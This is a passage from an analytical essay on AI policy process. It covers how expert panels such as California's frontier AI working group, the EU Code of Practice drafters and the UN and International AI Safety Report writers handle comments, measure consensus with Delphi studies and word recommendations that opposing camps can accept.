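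The final report has a new paragraph headed "Freedom of expression". Citing CDT's guide, it advises that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. The list of changes also mentions the First Amendment.

CDT's letter probably contributed to this. The request was specific, the change came afterwards, and the final report cites a document that the letter had recommended. This isn't proof, because the guide had been public for a month before the draft appeared, several of the 24 reviewers were law professors who could have raised the same point, and nobody outside the group can read the other submissions. The final report does not adopt another suggestion from the same letter. CDT pointed out that companies increasingly improve a model through many small updates, each too minor to need a new safety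 report, and suggested that they report at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

A shared citation is weaker evidence of a commenter's influence when the document is well known. The AI Alliance recommended a federal report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the final text cites it. But many other commenters had pointed to the same report, and anyone writing about open models in 2025 would have known it.

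*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) introduces three sets of comments that four researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, submitted on 8 April in their own names. The researchers quoted the draft and often proposed replacement sentences, which made it easier to check what happened to their requests.

The comments on whistleblowers came from Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. According to the draft, a company can do something risky, and break its own policies, without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold feared that legislators would read this as advice to protect only employees who report a breach of company policy. Under such a law, stricter safety policies would give a company's employees more to report, so companies would have a reason to keep their policies weak. They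 proposed the federal standard instead, which protects a person who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

They also asked that the report mention section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects public and private employees who report lawbreaking, and that it recommend a secure government hotline or office for reports about AI.

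The final report adopted none of the three. It still describes actions that "clearly pose a risk and violate company policies", and it omits the Labor Code section and the hotline. Keeping the wording is defensible, since the sentence gives an example and does not set a condition. A hotline was arguably too detailed for a report about principles. Leaving out the Labor Code section is much harder to justify, because the report was written to advise California, it discusses federal and European whistleblower law, and Bullock and Arnold had supplied a sentence ready to paste in. The feedback summary shows that the group knew commenters had asked about existing protections.

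Liability fared worse. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments under the same main title, objected to a sentence suggesting that incentives to buy insurance could make companies take public safety more seriously. They argued that companies insure against damages they might have to pay, so they have little reason to insure if the law doesn't make them pay for harm. They proposed adding "clear liability rules" to the sentence. They also objected to a claim that outside risk assessment could have realigned fossil fuel companies' incentives. Climate science has been clear for decades, and knowing the risks has not been enough to change those companies' behaviour. In their view, outside assessment could at most have built support for a carbon price, and liability is the closest equivalent for AI.

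Both sentences appear in the final report word for word. A third request was partly met. Weil and Arnold had warned against "safe harbours" that would protect AI companies from lawsuits in exchange for modest steps such as publishing information. The draft used the same term for legal protection for independent researchers who test models. A footnote in the final report explains that the term covers only the researchers. This removes a possible confusion, but Weil and Arnold had asked for a position on protecting companies, and the footnote doesn't give one.

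The group's summary of the feedback never mentions liability, even among the topics it considered out of scope. The group could reasonably have decided that liability was too contentious or too far from its remit, but anyone who relied on the summary would conclude that nobody had raised it.

One of the 24 reviewers, David Evan Harris of Berkeley, complained about the same omission six days after publication, so being named at the front of the report didn't mean that he approved of it. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025), he and the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Mehta Stein wrote that the report lacked "any substantive consideration of AI liability". They expected this to stall liability bills until at least 2026, and compared Newsom's decision to commission a report with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. But they supported several transparency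 bills that they thought the report could help. The group didn't publish the reviewers' comments, so outsiders can't tell whether Harris had raised liability during the review.

The remaining set of comments shows that it can be hard to tell why a text changed, even when it moved in the direction a commenter wanted. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), writing on how to decide which models a law covers, asked for more emphasis on keeping thresholds up to date. They warned that more efficient algorithms or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could make a compute threshold obsolete. The revised section stresses updating and mentions both developments, but many other commenters had also asked for thresholds that could change. Arnold and Bernardo had also proposed four more criteria for choosing a threshold, including how easily a company could get around it, but the revised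 section kept only the original three.

It is therefore easier to show that a comment was refused than that it had influence. If the sentence it criticized is unchanged, the comment failed, whatever the authors thought of it, but a revision could have had several causes, and only the authors know which mattered.

### Compulsory answers at the National Academies

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, send each committee's draft report to outside experts whose names the committee doesn't know during the review. The committee must answer every comment in writing and explain why it rejects any criticism. An independent monitor and a review coordinator check the answers, and the Academies do not release the report until both are satisfied.

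The published report names the reviewers and states that nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions and that they did not see the final draft before its release. California's acknowledgments have no such statement, and including one would have made Harris's position clear from the start. Congress added the legal duty to name reviewers to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997, in a section written for the Academies and one other body.

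This procedure makes it hard for authors to ignore an awkward comment, as seems to have happened with liability in California's summary. The comments and answers remain confidential, which lets reviewers be blunter, especially about colleagues, but means the public has to trust the monitor. The rule also covers only invited reviewers. If California had adopted it, the authors would have had to answer anything Harris raised, but not the comments from Weil and Arnold, who wrote in as members of the public.

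Answering 24 experts point by point could also add weeks or months to a project, which is a serious drawback in a field that moves so fast. A small panel could adopt the most useful part of the process with little extra work by asking one respected outsider to read the comments beside the revised draft and confirm in print that the authors had answered them.

### Several drafts and a thousand participants in Europe

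The European Union used a much larger process for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, and independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, drafted the code in four working groups. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. An opening consultation in 2024 drew almost 430 submissions, roughly seven times as many as California received.

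Some people worked on both documents. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright, and Anka Reuel, another author of the California report, was a vice-chair of the one on governance. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Because there were three drafts, participants could see whether an objection had worked and try again if it had not. In California, Weil and Arnold did not learn that they had failed until the final report appeared.

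The most contested change was to the list of risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to an optional list and left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act protested. The final version kept the four but also required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they looked for further dangers. The text also became shorter, from eighteen commitments in the third draft to twelve in the final version.

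Campaigners blamed the companies for the weaker passages. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access. The developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants joined large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on which ones should be answered.

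The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It reasoned that developers were the ones who would have to follow the Code, and it promised the other participants minutes of the discussions. Everyone could also comment in writing on each draft. Defenders of the process can add that the companies didn't get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

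Meta's refusal doesn't settle the matter, because a company can win concessions and still dislike the result. The change on discrimination doesn't settle it either. Companies had reason to want a shorter list, but the chairs could have concluded on their own that discrimination was a poor fit for the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Giving developers extra time was reasonable for technical questions, such as how long a safety test takes, but it is much harder to justify for deciding which harms should count, where developers have no special expertise. Minutes also record less than a conversation conveys, so the other participants never had quite the same opportunity to persuade the chairs.

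### Keeping a record that outsiders can use

Neither California nor the Academies gives the public enough information to follow a comment through to a decision. A usable record would have one entry for each request, so a long letter might need ten. Applied to one of Bullock and Arnold's requests, an entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commenter and date | Bullock and Arnold, 8 April 2025 |
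| Passage | Existing whistleblower protections, section 3.3 |
| Request | Mention section 1102.5 of the Labor Code; replacement sentence supplied |
| Decision | Not adopted |
| Reason | None published |
| Final wording | Discusses existing protections without mentioning section 1102.5 |

With about 60 submissions, the record might run to several hundred entries, many of them duplicates that the authors could answer together. The convener should publish it with the full comments and a copy of the draft that marks every change. The record should include supportive comments too, because they distinguish a passage that ten people praised and one attacked from a passage that drew only attacks. People who need confidentiality could be identified only by sector, provided the form asks them to choose before they submit anything. It is too late to ask once the group has promised everyone anonymity.

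Authors will most want to skip giving the reason for each decision, because reasons take time to write and give critics something to attack. But a short reason is often enough. If the group had written "outside our remit," Weil and Arnold would have known why it had left liability aside, and legislators would have known that it had not judged liability a bad idea.

Some signs that a review is only for show are visible before it starts. The panel may have already announced its conclusions, or the deadline for comments may leave too little time before publication to rewrite a chapter. California's ten weeks allowed real revision, and the text did change in substance. A feedback form with questions mainly about general impressions is a weaker sign, and California's form was partly like this.

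Other warning signs appear only in the final version. One is that every change adds a paragraph or a caveat and no recommendation is weakened, strengthened or dropped, since authors can add material without reconsidering anything. Another is a long list of distinguished reviewers with no account of what they criticised. The most telling check, which takes an afternoon, is whether the authors' own summary includes the main objections of a few critics who published their comments. In California, the summary includes most of them but omits liability.

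## Measuring how far a panel agrees

Readers of the California and Atlantic Council reports can't tell how many people agreed with a given point, or how firmly. A panel can show this by asking its members to rate each proposal and publishing the ratings. The best-known way to do this is a Delphi study. Medical researchers use the method heavily, and most of the evidence on how it goes wrong comes from them, so some of it may not apply to politics.

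### How a Delphi study works

*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies. A typical Delphi study has five steps.

1. The organisers write statements. They can take them from earlier research or collect ideas from the panel with open questions.
2. Members rate each statement privately, most often on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organisers may know who gave which rating, but the other members don't.
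3. The organisers show everyone the group's ratings, often with a summary of the comments and a reminder of the member's own answer.
4. Members rate the statements again and can keep or change their answers.
5. The organisers stop. They may have fixed the number of rounds at the start, or they may wait until enough statements reach the consensus threshold or until the ratings stop moving.

Just over half of the 287 studies held three rounds. Only 9% stopped because the ratings had become stable, and Schifano and Niederberger could not work out the stopping rule for 46%. Stability is the best reason to stop, because ratings can become stable even when panellists disagree. If a panel splits in half two rounds in a row, its organisers will probably learn nothing more from another round.

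On an AI panel, private ratings let an employee in a company's government-affairs team support a licensing rule without the company finding out, and let a junior researcher contradict a famous one. But members cannot ask each other what they meant, so misunderstandings last longer than they would in a meeting. About one in six of the health studies also included a meeting.

### A version that looks for disagreement

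The classic method suits questions that have a right answer nobody knows yet, such as when a model will be able to do a certain task. The question of whether governments should license frontier models has no correct rating for the panel to converge on, though more information may change some minds.

In 1970 Murray Turoff described the policy Delphi for questions like this. Its organisers recruit people with opposing views and ask them to rate separately how desirable a policy is and how likely or practical it is, and to explain their ratings. Someone who rates a treaty as desirable but unlikely may change their mind if a drafter finds a way to get China to sign. Someone who rates it as undesirable won't, and a single question about support wouldn't distinguish between them.

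Collecting members' reasons is usually more useful for a consensus report than calculating an average, because a convener who knows why members object can try a different proposal. It also takes more work, because somebody has to read the explanations and sort them fairly. Of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 62% did not report how they had analysed written comments.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in Europe. Its data show why a panel needs more than one measure of agreement.

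### What the usual measures capture

Most organisers report the percentage of members who agree, usually counting "agree" and "strongly agree" together. In the health studies the most common thresholds were 70%, 75% and 80%. Organisers may also report the median (the middle answer when all the answers are in order) and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers). On a five-point scale, an interquartile range of 0 or 1 means the middle half of the answers differed by at most one point.

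Ojanen and colleagues asked 18 experts how important various factors were for keeping EU rules on AI up to date. Eleven rated a definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies "somewhat important" or "very important", and eleven said the same of an approach that sorts uses of AI by risk. Both had a median of 4 and a mean of 3.61. But answers about the definition were more spread out, with an interquartile range of 2, compared with 1 for the risk-based approach. Six people thought the definition very important and two thought it not important at all, while opinions on the risk-based approach were milder, so a drafter should expect more disagreement over the definition.

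The interquartile range can miss disagreement from a small group. If 25 members of a panel rate a proposal 4 and the five who work for AI companies rate it 1, the median is 4 and the interquartile range is zero. The organisers have to count each group's ratings separately to see the split.

The following example is invented. A panel has three camps of ten members each and votes on two proposals.

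| Supporters (invented figures) | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Civil society | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Company staff | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Whole panel | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Least favourable camp | 20% | 70% |

Both proposals have 70% support, but A is likely to face more organised opposition. Eight of the ten company members don't support it, and their employers will probably lobby against it. Proposal B's nine doubters are spread evenly across the panel, and it may be hard to find an organisation that would campaign against it. The panel could still recommend A, since companies may dislike a good rule because it costs them money. But if the panel calls A a consensus, it should say who disagreed.

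*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who choose which outcomes medical trials should measure, also warns that pooling everyone's scores hides differences between groups and makes the result depend on how many people each group has on the panel. Weighting the groups would correct for their sizes, but the handbook notes that there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

Counting by camp has drawbacks too. Somebody has to define the camps, and a panel that looks united when members are grouped by party may be divided by employer. In a camp of two, one person's change of mind moves the result by 50 percentage points. Publishing the figure for a very small camp can also reveal how a member voted. Schifano and Niederberger recommend at least ten people in each group and suggest that organisers may need to invite five to ten times that many. Few AI panels are nearly that large; the Atlantic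 Council had 19 commissioners in all.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

In April 2024 Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, 29 of whom answered at least one of two questionnaires. Twenty-two answered the first and 19 answered the second, but only 12 answered both. Most respondents worked for universities, think tanks, campaign groups or EU institutions. Two people from industry answered the first questionnaire, and a third answered only the second.

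The researchers called agreement above 80% high, above 70% medium and above 60% low. Their most interesting result was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. The table gives average ratings from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
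| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Governments severely restrict larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

When panelists rate both the desirability and the probability of each policy, the authors can at least tell readers which recommendations they expect to fail without unusual effort. A global agreement, for example, would top a list based only on desirability but might be left off one based only on probability, although a report can sometimes make a policy more likely by recommending it.

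The experts also agreed strongly, at 84%, that giving enforcers enough resources was important to keep the EU's rules from going out of date. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Support for EU regulation of chips and computing power was 58%, below even the lowest threshold.

The experts also rejected industry self-regulation, with 80% disagreeing that the EU should continue to rely on it for general-purpose AI. Ojanen and colleagues classed this as high consensus, although their own rule required a result above 80%. The published percentages fit 16 answers out of 20, but the researchers report only 19 complete responses. The mean and standard deviation in their appendix fit 15 out of 19, which is 79%, or medium consensus. On either count the experts clearly disliked self-regulation, but one person's answer could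 change the consensus label.

The makeup of the panel matters much more than that one answer. In a second invented example, ten of a panel's 30 members work in industry. All ten support relying on self-regulation, and 80% of the other members oppose it. So 16 of the 30 oppose it, or 53%, which is below all three thresholds. If each group's views stayed the same, opposition would be 70% if industry held an eighth of the seats and 60% if it held a quarter.

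If all 13 of the Atlantic Council's 19 commissioners who came from technology companies had supported self-regulation, it would have had at least 68% support. The European thresholds would have classed that as low consensus in the opposite direction. The example exaggerates, because real companies disagree with each other more. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their panel's lack of industry members may have increased its faith in formal regulation. Their finding is good evidence about the views of European academics, officials and campaigners, but almost no evidence about those of companies.

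The study is closer to two linked surveys than to a usual Delphi. The researchers told members about the first round only in general terms and asked different questions in the second. Their reasons included the volume of comments and a wish to let new people join. But no one re-rated an earlier answer, so the results can't show whether members persuaded each other.

### What 272 experts thought about AI risks

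A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds of ratings between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) worked at frontier AI companies.

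The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, the expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who thought a disaster unlikely but possible could put, say, five points on it. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

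Between rounds the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, other people's comments and summaries of the comments, some of which an AI model had written. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
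| Developers or states racing each other | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

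A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The order of the top five means little, because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 and the groups who rated them were partly different. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about it.

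Each expert could choose up to three risks that worried them most, and their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. A legislature that asked this panel which risk to tackle first would not get a clear answer.

The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable and who should act. On most risks they rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable but no more than moderately responsible. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers counted answers to these questions as consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it.

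Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of results where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The 90% rule doesn't explain this difference, because it is looser in the middle of the scale, where three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3. Only two are within one point of 5.

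Saeri and colleagues distinguish between disagreements that evidence could settle and disagreements about values. Better data could show how exposed hospitals are to a certain failure, but not how much blame a developer deserves for what its customers do. One expert compared a general-purpose model to a knife, which a manufacturer cannot make safe without making it useless, and wanted users to bear more responsibility. Another compared developers to social media companies, which are in the best position to step in. Another study would do little to settle a dispute like this, so a panel has to bargain instead.

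To save people time, the researchers filled in their earlier answers for them in later rounds. This was sensible with 24 risks and several questions about each, and it may help explain why 214 of the 272 people finished all three rounds. But it also made keeping an answer the easiest option, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence of a firm opinion.

The study did not assess which safeguards would work. An earlier paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023), surveyed experts on safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the models, the California veto and the federal bills that panels argue about today. Saeri and colleagues suggest a new Delphi study on how effective and practical different safeguards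 are, which would be more useful to a legislature than another ranking of dangers.

### Why members change their ratings

Ratings often move closer together between rounds. Members may have learned from each other, as the organisers hope, or they may have gone along with the majority.

*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) examines the answers of 628 mental health professionals who judged whether each of 160 or more aspects of patients' lives was relevant to treating schizophrenia. The professionals then saw what percentage of the group had called each aspect relevant, and judged them all again. They left 89% of their answers unchanged. Support for an aspect usually grew in the next round if at least 75% of the group had called it relevant, and usually shrank if fewer had.

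Barrios and colleagues conclude that people move towards a majority only when it is large. If they are right, a panel's organisers can affect the outcome just by telling members what percentage of them agreed. But there are other possible explanations. The researchers had told members to keep the final list as short as possible, which gave them a reason to drop doubtful items when they rated again. And where fewer than half had called an item relevant, members who withdrew their support were joining the majority. Nobody re-rated the items without seeing the percentages, so the study cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of thinking again.

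In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) invited patients and health professionals in three cancer studies to explain why they had changed a score. The most common of the 2,068 explanations they could classify was having had time to reflect (23%). In another 21%, people described trying to see the question from someone else's position, and about two thirds of these explanations mentioned other people's scores. People mentioned patients' scores far more often than professionals' scores, so they don't seem to have been simply deferring to status.

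So some scores change between rounds for reasons unrelated to the rest of the panel. A member who says that other people's scores influenced them may have been persuaded or may have conformed. Many people who changed a score gave no reason, and few would write that they wanted to fit in. The best protection against conformity is to show members the arguments as well as the percentages. Barrios and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their answers less when they saw reasons than when they saw statistics. Fewer ratings will change, but a change that follows an argument is much better evidence of persuasion.

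The organisers also have to decide whose ratings to show each panellist. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, randomly assigned patients and professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings, shown separately. Patients and professionals agreed on 65% to 82% of decisions about which items to keep, depending on the trial, when they saw only their own group's ratings, and on 74% to 94% when they saw both. According to Schifano and Niederberger, another randomised study did not confirm the effect.

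Showing members each other's scores might have a weaker effect still on an AI panel. Patients and surgeons both want the treatment to succeed, whereas a company lobbyist and a campaigner for slower development may want opposite things, and the scores could just confirm what each already suspected. Organisers should probably show them anyway, because members will need to know where the opposition is when they negotiate a text.

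### How poor design creates agreement

Organisers can create agreement by the way they word a statement. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, advise researchers not to impose their own views on participants. Ojanen and colleagues asked whether the EU should "proactively regulate" computing power and chips "instead of merely focusing on the downstream use cases of AI". The word "merely" makes focusing on downstream uses sound inadequate. The statement didn't produce a consensus, but a neutral version might have had even less support.

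Their statement about self-regulation has a different fault, because it groups technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice under a label that many people dislike. An expert who wanted a legally binding code of practice would have had trouble answering. Separate statements would have shown which part people were rejecting. Organisers who are unsure about their wording can write one version for the position and one against it, show each to half the panel and see whether the results match.

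Vague statements are harder to catch because nobody complains about them. Almost everyone will agree that developers should test their models responsibly. If a statement gets 95% support on a panel that disagrees about everything else, the organisers should ask what it would require a company to do.

Members who drop out can also make a panel look more united. If 20 of 30 members (67%) support a proposal and five of the ten opponents leave before the next round, support rises to 80% although nobody has changed their mind. In the health studies where the panel didn't grow, it shrank by an average of 19%, and other researchers suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of members who left and members who stayed. They can also invite everyone to every round, including people who missed one. In an experiment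 that Schifano and Niederberger describe, this produced a response rate of 61%, compared with 46% when the organisers invited only those who had answered the previous round.

Organisers have the most freedom when they choose the threshold after seeing the results, and readers often cannot tell whether they did. In the review, 36% of studies reported setting their definition of consensus in advance, 3% reported setting it afterwards, and 61% did not report when they set it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, mentions one in which thresholds ranged from 20% to 100%. Among the European experts, 78% thought it important to keep updating the AI Act through secondary legislation, which would count as consensus at a threshold of 70% or 75% but not at 80%.

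Even careful researchers can leave the rule for agreement unclear. Saeri and colleagues gave their threshold as more than 60% of answers exactly on the median in their description of the method, but as more than 50% in their supplementary material. Ojanen and colleagues took their thresholds from an earlier study, which limited their freedom, but for each statement they reported whichever two neighbouring answers the most experts chose, even if one was "neutral". When 41% of the experts thought severe restrictions on larger models unlikely and another 41% were neutral, they recorded high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", though most readers would say that those experts hadn't made up their minds.

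An organiser can avoid most of this by publishing, before the first round, the scale, the threshold and the answers that will count as agreement. The report should give the number of people who chose each answer, in total and also by camp where the camps are large enough to protect anonymity. Anyone who thinks the 70% threshold is too low or the camps are badly drawn can then do their own count.

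## Wording recommendations that opponents can accept

Ratings show a panel where its members disagree, but drafters still have to write sentences that all of them will accept. They usually do this by leaving out whatever one side would have objected to. This can produce a real agreement or a sentence that commits nobody to anything.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the August report in which the think tank IFP proposed setting thresholds for automated AI research, uses several of these techniques. It is one organisation's report, and its seven authors did not need approval from a member of an opposing camp. But they wrote it for policymakers who disagree about the danger, so they had much the same drafting problem as a mixed panel.

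### Narrowing the scope

A panel can drop subjects that would divide or distract it. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its first edition, which the California report relied on, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies cover the broader concerns.

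The second edition's narrower scope let the writers concentrate on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But readers can't tell how the writers would rank the subjects they dropped against the ones they kept. A minister who treated the edition as a list of AI's main dangers might conclude that bias had become less of a problem. A panel that narrows its scope should at least say so, as this one does in a footnote.

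Sometimes the convener narrows the scope before the panel meets. The UN General Assembly restricted its scientific panel to non-military uses of AI, so the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. Governments would probably not have agreed to a panel that could examine their weapons programmes, but the restriction leaves a global assessment of AI's risks incomplete. The panel quotes the resolution that set the restriction, so readers can see that the omissions were not a scientific judgement.

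### Principles instead of bill text

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy keeps to principles, and legislators use similarly general wording when they can't settle a technical question. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". The phrase will still make sense when today's tests are obsolete, and people who disagree about which tests work can all vote for it. But someone will eventually have to choose the tests, and that choice could decide how much it costs a company to comply.

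IFP is more specific when it asks Congress to legislate on transparency. It names three bills and describes the clauses it likes, including one in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Nobody can object to "timely reporting", but a company's lawyer can object to 72 hours, so support for the deadline means more.

Even so, IFP praises the reporting rules without defending the bills' other provisions. It notes that some of the bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would regulate much more than disclosure, but calls those provisions outside its report's scope. A member of Congress has to vote on the whole bill, though, and can't tell from the report whether IFP wants it to pass.

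### Findings without recommendations

Like the UN panel, Bengio and colleagues leave policy to governments and make no specific recommendations. More than 30 people wrote their report. Specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the text, so a government or company could object to a sentence but not block it.

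Where experts disagree, the writers often set out the range of views. For example, they write that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This range covers the forecasts of both optimists and sceptics, but it does little to help a government plan unless the writers also say how likely each outcome is. The second edition adds more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which should help.

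Leaving out recommendations did not keep every government's support. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

The United Nations panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", as the UN's climate panel does, but its report comes close to prescribing policy in places. The governance chapter says that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary measures. It also calls regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN-based platform as a promising place to hold them. The panel admits that there is little evidence on how well existing governance measures work, so its advice to combine law with voluntary measures rests more on its members' judgement than on their findings. Its support for a UN-based platform also needs a stronger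 argument than most recommendations do, because it is a UN panel.

The clearest calls for action came from people speaking outside the report. In his speech at the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). In a press release, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were too high (United Nations, 2026). This division of labour is sensible, because a politician can take responsibility for a political demand. But news coverage may well merge the demand with the report's findings, and a member who agreed only to the findings could then seem to have endorsed the demand.

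The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, involves governments much more closely. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how it works:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors with a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions.
2. The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree. They don't vote.
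3. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. They can also set out rival interpretations.
4. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. Neither AI assessment has a similar arrangement. A government that has argued over every line will find it harder to dismiss the result than one that only nominated an adviser.

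The procedure is slow, however. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and a summary of AI's capabilities could be out of date before governments finished editing it. Critics also say that seeking consensus favours outcomes that scientists can quantify and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a report that included only what everyone accepted might contain very little about them.

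### Whether AI researchers could form a consensus

Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of the California report, thinks AI policy needs an institution whose job is to create agreement among scientists. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* brings it together, but he found no established process for resolving disagreements among experts. He thinks the international AI summits are too political to do this. US vice-president Kamala Harris called for action on the full spectrum of AI risks at the 2023 summit, but her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

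Bommasani proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. NeurIPS could start cheaply with a permanent working group, a special track for papers on disputed policy questions, and public debates with surveys before and after. He would begin with technical questions that delay legislation, such as which tests of a model are valid and how to set the threshold at which a law applies.

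One objection is that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, that its scope has always grown and that peer review already helps to form consensus. Another objection is that AI researchers are too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long effort, and that people with different priorities can still agree on better measurement. As an example, he cites the widespread view that experts should judge open models by their marginal risk. But that is agreement on the criterion, and experts still disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

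NeurIPS's heavy dependence on funding from the AI industry is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges the dependence and expects conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers to be enough. But the stakes would be higher than in an ordinary review, because a test that NeurIPS called valid could determine which companies a law covers.

Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel existed, and the panel may now fill part of the gap. However, its mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement, which is easier than resolving disputes. Even a consensus on testing would not settle how much risk a society should accept, and Bommasani recognises this by leaving ideological questions out of his plan.

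### Duties that depend on a trigger

A conditional duty lets a worried member and a sceptic agree without settling whose forecast is right. For example, President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report the results of certain safety tests if they had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Whatever the flaws of compute thresholds, a company could at least work out whether the rule applied to it.

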